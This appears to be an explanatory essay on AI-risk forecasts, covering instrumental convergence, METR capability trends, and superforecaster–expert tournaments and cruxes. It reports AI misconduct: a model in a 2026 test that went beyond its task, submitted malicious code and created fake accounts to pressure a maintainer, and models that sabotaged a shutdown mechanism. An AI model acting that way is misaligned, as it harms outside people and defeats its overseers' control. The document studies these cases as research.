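# Conceptual arguments and empirical trends in forecasts of AI risk

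## What are the two kinds of evidence in a forecast of AI risk?

A forecast of AI risk is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster of a stated size by a stated date. Researchers have gathered such forecasts since the 2010s, at first by surveying AI researchers and later by running tournaments in which participants argue and revise their numbers. The disaster varies from study to study. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked separately about human extinction and about "catastrophe", meaning the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. A forecaster can sensibly give a much higher number for catastrophe than for extinction.

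No AI system has caused anything on that scale, so forecasters can't count past cases. They use two kinds of evidence instead, conceptual arguments and observations. Conceptual arguments for or against AI risk rest on reasoning about goals, incentives and capabilities. Observations record what AI systems have done so far. They include both trends in what the systems can do and evidence of how they behave, which people often conflate.

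### The argument from goals to loss of control

The conceptual argument behind much of the worry goes roughly like this. Developers will build AI systems that pursue goals over long periods, because such systems are useful. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and very hard for a system to reach once someone has switched it off. So a capable system has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, whatever its goal. Training shapes goals only indirectly and may leave a system with goals its developers never intended. If that system is more capable than the people trying to correct it, they could permanently lose control of it.

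The step about resources and shutdown is called instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same sub-goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement in 2012. He argued that achieving certain sub-goals "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

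Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would be useful for many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would be useful to nearly everyone, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. A forecast of catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish this.

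One of those arguments is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their model agent moves between the states of a small world and collects a reward in each, and shutdown is a state with no exit. If any assignment of rewards to states is shuffled in every possible way, at least as many shuffles make it best to head for a region with many options as make it best to shut down. Thorstad replies that training does not shuffle values at random. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could in principle have had those numbers swapped, but that does not mean it could easily have happened. Thorstad also replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. By the same theorem, most agents should now enter this network and stay, which suggests that the number of options is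 a poor guide to what a real agent would do.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea and finds "at least an element of truth" in it. But Tarsney also proves that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power unless one already knows something about its goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the case people worry about most. Even then, the argument for catastrophe must also assume that developers cannot be confident before release that they have trained this tendency out, and that a superhuman agent seeking power would do catastrophic harm. The argument describes a mechanism and gives some reason to take it seriously, but it does not give a probability of catastrophe.

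### Trends in capability

The most prominent capability trend is growth in the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives AI models the same tasks and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the growth in this time horizon much better than a straight line did. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant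 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to measure.

A time horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long a model can work alone. A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail at some two-hour tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed at another third. Most of the tasks used to measure horizons also have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

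Projecting the trend forward requires a further assumption about its shape. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces a long dispute over whether technology grows exponentially or follows S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. The left half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so the data to date may fit both. The level at which an S-curve flattens is also hard to predict. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72%. Adoption in the United States has since passed 90%.

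### Evidence of behavior

A capability trend is evidence about when an AI system could do great damage. Whether the system would do that damage is a separate question, and the evidence on it has changed a good deal in the past three years.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence of specification gaming, where a system follows its instructions literally but not as intended. OpenAI once rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points than finishing. Hadshar found no public examples of AI systems seeking power against their developers' wishes. Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk, and several said that observed cases were only a small part of their reasons for concern. One gave perhaps 60%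 of the weight to concepts and 40% to examples, but admitted to "pulling this out of the air a little bit".

The empirical record has since grown. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm followed.

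It is not obvious what the episode is evidence of. The model was pursuing a task that people had given it, and neither account describes it hoarding resources for later or resisting shutdown. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation, the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were not real. This reasoning does not fully excuse the attacks, because the model also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Thorstad had asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors in order to cure cancer faster, and took its principled refusal as a sign that language models do not pursue badly stated goals at all costs. The simulation results weaken that inference, because they show that a model can answer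 such a question correctly and still act badly.

Alarming model outputs also call for caution, because different processes can produce the same output. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) lists several: confusion over instructions, role-play, a learned habit of finishing the task, and a real internal goal. Its main example is an experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow shutdown. Follow-up work traced much of the behavior to ambiguous instructions and incentives to complete the task. Grading rules also affect the results. When Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of model answers under different rules, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

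### Why nobody can score a forecast for 2100

Studies of AI risk usually compare superforecasters with domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists who have been among the most accurate forecasters in tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. The organizers choose domain experts for their knowledge of AI or existential risk, regardless of their forecasting record. This comparison follows earlier work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Karger notes that in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, ordinary people forecast as accurately as experts in some domains, and perhaps more accurately.

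Good forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. For AI, the reference class is hard to choose. If it is new technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers, the base rate is close to zero because none has ended humanity. If it is encounters between one species and a much more intelligent one, the record is far worse for the less intelligent species. History can't settle which class fits AI better, so forecasters need a conceptual argument about what AI is like before they can start counting cases.

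Tournaments find their best forecasters by comparing probabilities with outcomes over many questions. A question about 2100 has no outcome yet, and nobody could score the forecasts if humanity went extinct. Even if 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, that single result will hardly distinguish a forecaster who said 1% from one who said 20%, because they gave that outcome probabilities of 99% and 80%. Karger also concedes that researchers do not know how to elicit very small probabilities reliably, so the stated numbers could be too high or too low.

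### How evidence moves a forecast

Without outcomes, one can still ask whether people revise their forecasts sensibly. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gave the hypothesis before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds that person should give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

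In a hypothetical case, an independent laboratory catches a leading AI model copying itself to an outside server against instructions. Two forecasters agree that this is five times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that is not.

| | Prior | Prior odds | Odds after a ratio of 5 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1% | 1 to 99 | 5 to 99 | 4.8% |
| Forecaster B | 20% | 1 to 4 | 5 to 4 | 55.6% |

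Both sides saw the same news and interpreted it the same way, yet the gap between them grew from 19 percentage points to about 51. B's odds were about 25 times A's both before and after the news. Evidence that both sides interpret the same way cannot close that gap in odds.

People can also differ in the ratio. Forecaster C starts at 20%, like B, but suspects that models do such things because they are confused about their instructions, which would happen in safe worlds too. C therefore sets the ratio at 1.2 and moves only to 23.1%. A and C differ in both the starting probability and the ratio.

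Conceptual arguments can affect either the starting probability or the likelihood ratio. Someone who finds instrumental convergence persuasive may start at 20% on that basis alone. The same theory also affects the ratio, because it implies what evidence to expect and when. Hadshar, for instance, suggests that power-seeking may appear only in systems more goal-directed than those of 2023. On that view, its absence in 2023 was almost uninformative, with a ratio near 1. A forecaster who expected early warning signs would have taken the same absence as evidence of lower risk.

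Forecasters have given answers that fit this form. In a 2023 study, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover) was about 0.1% in a group of skeptics and 25% in the concerned group. Karger reports that the skeptics would move to about 1% if an independent body such as METR concluded that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Moving from odds of 1:999 to 1:99 implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. Because that finding would concern only what the models are able to do, the skeptics must already have some view of what systems with that ability would go on to do in order to update this much.

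The same holds for any capability trend. One would expect rapid progress before a catastrophe, but also before a very prosperous century. A steep curve alone therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for catastrophe. The ratio rises above 1 only if one adds a theory, for example that fast progress leaves too little time to find and fix misaligned goals.

Even for hypotheses closer to the data, the ratio depends on the hypothesis. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) discussed a METR study from November 2026 which estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Davidson moved strongly toward the view that AI will soon automate AI research, because the models were better at it, and improving faster, than Davidson had realized. Davidson moved only moderately toward expecting an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that point until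 it reaches superintelligence. An explosion depends on a feedback loop in which better models do more research, which yields still better models, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow that loop later.

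## How far apart are superforecasters and AI experts, and did debate bring them closer?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions about global disasters, debated their answers and then revised them. According to the tournament report, 89 participants were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI and 48 worked on biological risk, nuclear war, climate or long-run risks in general. A summary of the AI results by Hadshar and the institute gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts instead, but its table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so 80 cannot be right.

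### Stages and incentives

Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and after that in mixed teams, where each group could hear the other's arguments. In the fourth stage, they could also read another team's arguments before finalizing their forecasts. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments, and the organizers wanted these write-ups to change minds. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the 2022 call for participants, asked for persuasive explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes bonuses for people who wrote persuasive rationales and also predicted other participants' forecasts well.

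The organizers could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for accuracy, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Each forecaster gave a probability, guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and was scored on how close those guesses came. Someone who put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 5% but expected the superforecasters' median to be 0.5% could report both numbers honestly without lowering their score. The hope is that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also judge the evidence well.

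If that hope is justified, it favors the lower forecasts, because the best reciprocal scorers were less worried than everyone else. Hadshar reports that, in the top fifth of scorers, the median chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five experts, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters and 3% for all experts. This evidence is weak because it includes so few experts, and because superforecasters outscored experts only by better guessing the views of other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members spend a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Accuracy on questions that have since resolved doesn't settle the matter either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) puts its correlation with views on long-run risk close to zero.

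### The size of the gap

The median forecasts for AI were as follows. "Catastrophe" again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
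| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters differ more, in proportion, about 2030 than about 2100. For 2100, the experts' estimate is between five and six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times theirs for extinction. For 2030, the ratios are 35 and 200.

The two groups disagree mainly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median forecast for catastrophe suggests, roughly, that experts would expect about a quarter of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and superforecasters a bit under a fifth. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 (4%) was more likely than an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. This may be because, as Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *The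 Extinction Tournament* (2023), an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

Alexander, who writes the blog, noticed that when there was clear past data, as with global warming, the two groups used it in much the same way and got similar answers. They disagreed about things that had never happened. However, the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is, which arguments about AI would not change.

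Superforecasters' doubts that AI would get good enough in time don't seem to explain most of their disagreement with experts about extinction by 2100. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%, which narrowed the ratio between them from about nine to six. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, a ratio of little more than two. The comparison isn't clean, because the follow-up question was about human extinction and didn't specify that AI had to be the cause.

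It is also unclear how literally to take the smallest estimates. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower, equivalent to a drop from 1% to one in 100 million. In a comment on the institute's announcement, an employee guessed that the effect would be weaker among the participants, since the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could matter for an estimate like 0.0001%.

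Superforecasters gave AI risk high priority despite their low forecasts. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when asked, after the tournament, how to divide a hypothetical $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks.

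### Had the forecasters met the arguments?

In four months of discussion, neither side materially changed the other's forecasts, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the tournament report.

Alexander's explanation was that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before, possibly including some of the AI experts, who might have worked on something like robot arms. Even a smart person probably couldn't absorb it in a couple of months of debate that also covered a dozen other questions.

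Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, gave an account of taking part that lends Astral Codex Ten some support. McCluskey noticed nobody in the discussions with substantial expertise in machine learning, and felt as well informed about AI risk as any expert there. The organizers had spread the debate over 59 questions and asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. McCluskey would have dropped most of the questions and argued about a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters saw recent progress as another round of hype, and McCluskey found no way to get them to look closer. The one success was with someone who thought it a deep mystery how a machine could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and the problem then seemed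 solvable to them.

Other participants complained about the format in comments on the announcement. One recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic question and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. They described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant wondered whether comment threads could ever work well enough, and had wanted calls.

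This complaint rests on a handful of recollections. McCluskey saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants, and the tournament report describes a pool that included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. The AGI survey also counts against the idea that hype was the main issue, since superforecasters' risk estimates stayed far below the experts' even when they assumed AGI would arrive. Still, the complaint was fair enough to be worth testing. If it is right, skeptical forecasters should raise their estimates when they have more time, better opponents and fewer questions.

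### Eight weeks of closer argument

The institute had already run such a test when Alexander wrote. It was an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together after agreeing what evidence should change each side's views. It ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, with 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

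The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the tournament. All had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% there, and had impressed the organizers or other participants with the quality of their reasoning. For the concerned group, the organizers wanted people who would probably put it above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Several of the people they found also had strong forecasting records on short-run questions.

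The skeptics received a reading list that began with *Most Important Century*, a series of essays in which Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could make this century the most important in history. Most of the skeptics also attended three hour-long question sessions with experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

Every two weeks, each participant had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The rest of the debate happened on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative. The organizers paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week.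 The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. Either of two outcomes would count:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- Humanity suffers an "unrecoverable collapse". Starting before 2100, and continuously for at least a million years, either the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or the population stays below 1 million.

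This definition is very demanding. A world where AI runs everything and several billion people live on without any say would not meet it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten made a similar complaint about the tournament's threshold of 5,000 people. Chimpanzees survive in small numbers largely because some humans take an interest in them, and most of us would say they lost to humans. Yet humans in their position would not count as extinct. The definitions also differ too much to compare the concerned group's numbers directly with the 3% that tournament experts gave for extinction.

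### What eight weeks changed

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The prediction failed. The skeptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The concerned group moved more, with six members lowering their forecasts and none raising them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4, so the skeptics' arguments probably don't explain the whole shift. In odds, the concerned group's median was about 330 times the skeptics'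 at the start and about 210 times at the end.

Unlike the medians, the ranges show that the two groups' forecasts nearly overlapped by the end, with the most worried skeptic at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%. The skeptics still differed among themselves by a factor of 20,000, from 0.0001% to 2%, and had in common only that their forecasts were well below 20%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a less extreme outcome than existential catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median was 1%, about ten times their figure for existential catastrophe, so doubts that AI would kill the last survivors explain part of that lower figure. But the concerned group's median for the less extreme outcome was 32%, so the gap in percentage points was no narrower.

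### Could each side state the other's case?

In a final survey, participants named the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues then compared the arguments skeptics gave for their own side with those the concerned group expected them to give, and vice versa.

The lists match well. Both groups reported the skeptics as arguing that extinction requires many separate things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for risk rests on theory with few real examples, and that people will probably find ways to control dangerous systems. Both reported the concerned group as arguing that AI is improving fast, that alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) is an unsolved technical problem, that base rates are a poor guide to something unprecedented, that instrumental convergence is likely, and that competition makes developers careless.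 One skeptic, under the alias Blake, wrote the summary in the voice of the concerned group, complaining that "the risk-skeptic team has provided no convincing argument" against instrumental convergence.

The skeptics also argued that 2100 is too soon for an AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, even if one arrives eventually. The concerned group did not include this argument among the main points of its summary of the skeptics' views, although timing turned out to be one of the largest differences between the two groups.

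The skeptics had a blind spot too. Their account left out the claim that the concerned group put first on its own list, which was that *survival* needs many things to go right, several of them unlikely. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out the omission. A concerned participant with the alias Yael had compared the two positions using the word "conjunctive", which describes an outcome that needs several things to happen together. Yael wrote "Extinction looks conjunctive" for the skeptics and "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" for the concerned.

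The estimated risk depends heavily on which outcome one treats as requiring a chain of events. Suppose that extinction needs five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance given that the earlier ones have happened. The risk is then about 3%. If survival instead needs five things to go right, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the risk is about 67%, even though each step will probably go well. Two people can know all of each other's arguments and still disagree about which outcome should be the default, and so about who has to supply the long chain of reasoning.

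The survey makes it hard to believe that the skeptics simply hadn't heard the case for concern, but it is weaker evidence of deep understanding. Listing someone's arguments is easier than reasoning from them, and the researchers themselves judged that the lists matched. Some participants said that the other group had misunderstood them or had its facts wrong. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied.

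Near the end of the project, one of the two domain experts among the skeptics circulated their own draft paper on why AI was unlikely to replace human labor by 2043. The expert later told readers of Astral Codex Ten that it drew little engagement. The expert thought this was because the concerned group cared about human disempowerment by 2100, which could happen without full automation by 2043.

### Why understanding did not lead to agreement

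Some readers found it suspicious that intelligent people could talk for so long and still disagree so much. One cited Aumann's agreement theorem, under which two rational people with the same prior must have equal probabilities if each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Another replied that people need not start from the same prior. That seems right, since sharing evidence does not remove a difference in starting odds. A failure to converge therefore does not prove that anyone reasoned badly.

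Karger and colleagues give a less charitable explanation for the lack of movement in the tournament's forecasts. They think it would be puzzling if participants had been methodical Bayesians, but makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and forecasting events too distant to prove them wrong soon. In support, they note that people who strongly believed in AI risk gave unusually extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

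The first observation is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who believes that danger arrives only with far more capable systems will forecast an ordinary 2024 and an alarming 2100, whether or not that belief is biased. The overestimate is harder to excuse, because what other people think is a matter of fact and participants had an incentive to get it right. It suggests that the worried participants had spent a lot of time among people who agreed with them, but it does not show that they were wrong about AI.

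The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that personality might also explain some of the disagreement. Skeptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, which might indicate conscientiousness, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Nobody has tested this explanation. The institute also found that concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, a difference that could keep two people disagreeing no matter how well they understood each other.

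*Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 completed adversarial collaborations on other topics. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that it was complicated. The survey left out projects that collapsed, so these figures probably overstate how often the method changes minds. By this standard, the AI study doesn't look like an unusual failure. Most of its participants changed their forecasts, but the changes were small compared with the gap between the two sides.

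### Agreement about a longer future

The two groups were much closer on some questions that people often consider central to the dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely it was that "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would exist by 2100. The skeptics' median was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. The skeptics expected AI to become very capable but still thought an existential catastrophe was very unlikely.

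This agreement is a little weaker than it looks, because two people can both expect the technology "by 2100" when one expects it in 2035 and the other in 2095. Some skeptics added that AI would need physical as well as cognitive abilities to do severe damage, or that a long tail of tasks would still require humans.

The groups also gave similar answers about the next thousand years. This question covered a broader set of bad outcomes: AI causes human extinction, misaligned AI halves the population, or average human well-being drops below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The median total probability was 30% among the skeptics and 40% in the concerned group. The concerned group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs more evenly over the millennium.

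The dispute may not be entirely about timing, because the questions about 2100 and the next thousand years differed in both their deadlines and their lists of outcomes. A skeptic might get to 30% by thinking that AI will eventually make human life miserable, without ever finding extinction likely. The tournament's follow-up survey does suggest that time accounts for some of the change, since moving only the date from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' forecast and hardly affected the experts'. We can't tell from these medians how much of the change came from the deadline and how much from the outcomes. Agreement on a probability for the year 3000 is also weak, since such forecasts are rough. One concerned participant described a forecast in the study as a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and a skeptic thought all long-term forecasts of this kind very unreliable.

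The groups differed most sharply on when, if ever, AI will have replaced humans as the main force that decides what happens, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

The typical skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would beat people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100, but then expected people to stay in charge for another 350 years or so. This combination is surprising, though it could be reasonable. Owners, laws and armies would still exist after something smarter appeared, and a system that is better than us at 95% of tasks may be far from the superintelligence the concerned group had in mind. Still, expecting such a long delay is a substantial claim about what happens after AI becomes capable, and watching capabilities improve won't be enough to test it. The institute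 lists the reasons behind this delay among its open questions.

Some members of the skeptic group disliked the label. One, under the alias Gus, wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies, since both were far too high.

### How far the results generalize

After the study came out, a reader of Astral Codex Ten dismissed the result as selection bias, arguing that the most skeptical superforecasters and the most worried safety researchers would of course not change their minds. The reader was right about the size of the gap. The organizers chose people because they disagreed, so the 0.12% and 20% figures are weak evidence of what superforecasters or AI experts in general believe. The tournament's numbers are a better guide, and the gap there was much smaller.

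Selection also makes the lack of persuasion less surprising. The skeptics had already taken part in a four-month tournament meant to change minds, and had finished with forecasts below 1%. Anyone the standard arguments could easily persuade may well have changed their mind during the tournament, and so would not have qualified as a skeptic. The study shows that more of the same kind of argument does little for people who have already resisted it. A thoughtful person hearing the case for the first time might respond quite differently.

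Each group had 11 people, so the median is the sixth-ranked forecast, and a single revision can shift it. The move from 0.10% to 0.12% is too small to interpret. There was also no comparison group that followed the news that spring but skipped the debate, so it is hard to tell how the debate itself affected the concerned group's forecasts.

Open Philanthropy, which has funded a great deal of work on AI risk, paid for the study, recommended or approved domain experts for the concerned group, suggested much of the skeptics' reading, and supplied a speaker. If its involvement biased the study, it should have helped the case for concern get a strong hearing, so the result is more convincing evidence that the skeptics were hard to persuade. But the study is less convincing evidence of what AI experts think, because a network of people who already took the risk seriously had chosen who would speak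 for the concerned side. The skeptics also got extra reading and seminars that the concerned group did not, so the study tested more thoroughly whether the best case for concern would persuade skeptics than whether the best case for skepticism would persuade the concerned group.

The tournament had a milder form of the same problem. Readers of the institute's announcement noted that 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risk may not be typical of their field.

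Critics have also questioned the participants' motives. Some readers suspected that AI safety experts gain attention from alarming numbers. Others answered that a superforecaster's reputation can only benefit from predicting human survival, since nobody would be alive to criticize the forecast if it were wrong. Neither claim comes with evidence. Alexander doubted that incentives explained much in the tournament, because most of the money rewarded things other than predicting extinction.

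Both studies are also old by the standards of this field. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the collaboration ended less than three months after GPT-4's release. Participants in the collaboration argued about systems that would copy themselves, resist shutdown or deceive their developers when such behavior was still almost entirely hypothetical.

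## Which near-term events would change each side's forecast?

The 2023 adversarial collaboration tested whether debate would bring the skeptics and the concerned group closer together, and also tried to find out what evidence would do so. The organizers asked participants to look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, long before anyone can settle a question about 2100, and measured how much each one would matter.

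Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes with large *expected* effects on a forecast, weighting the size of each possible change by its probability. People often use "crux" more broadly, for anything that would change their mind, however unlikely it is. For example, an AI that killed a million people next year would alarm any skeptic, but a skeptic who thinks this almost impossible doesn't expect to learn much by waiting to see whether it happens.

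### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Participants and staff came up with about 250 candidate cruxes. Every two weeks the staff picked about 11 of the most promising, quickly turned them into "flash" forecasting questions, 33 in all, and asked participants to spend around ten minutes on each. Four of the most promising ideas then got more careful wording and about an hour of each participant's time. They concerned dangerous AI capabilities, escalating AI disasters, US regulation of AI and explosive economic growth.

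For each question, participants gave three probabilities: that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (U, for "ultimate question"), that the crux event happens (C), and that the catastrophe occurs given that the crux event has happened, written P(U|C). The organizers calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event does *not* happen from the other three:

P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] ÷ [1 − P(C)]

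Most participants seem to have treated the event as a clue about what the world would be like in 2030, and not only as a cause of more or less risk. Someone might raise their forecast on learning that the United States had passed strict AI rules, because something frightening had probably prompted the rules, and still think the rules were helpful. We therefore can't infer from these numbers which policies participants thought would reduce risk.

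### How much would an answer teach someone?

Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own forecast. The study based it on the log score, which grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. VOI is the improvement in that score, on the catastrophe question, that a forecaster expects from learning whether the crux event happens:

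VOI = P(C) × KL[P(U|C) ‖ P(U)] + P(not C) × KL[P(U|not C) ‖ P(U)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

KL[*p* ‖ *q*] = *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*))

Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and thinks it 35% likely that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happened, they would raise their forecast to 28%. To be consistent, they must lower their forecast to 15.7% if no AI does this by 2030.

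| | Probability | New forecast | KL from 20% | Probability × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 35% | 28% | 0.0080 | 0.0028 |
| Event doesn't happen | 65% | 15.7% | 0.0027 | 0.0017 |
| VOI | | | | 0.0045 |

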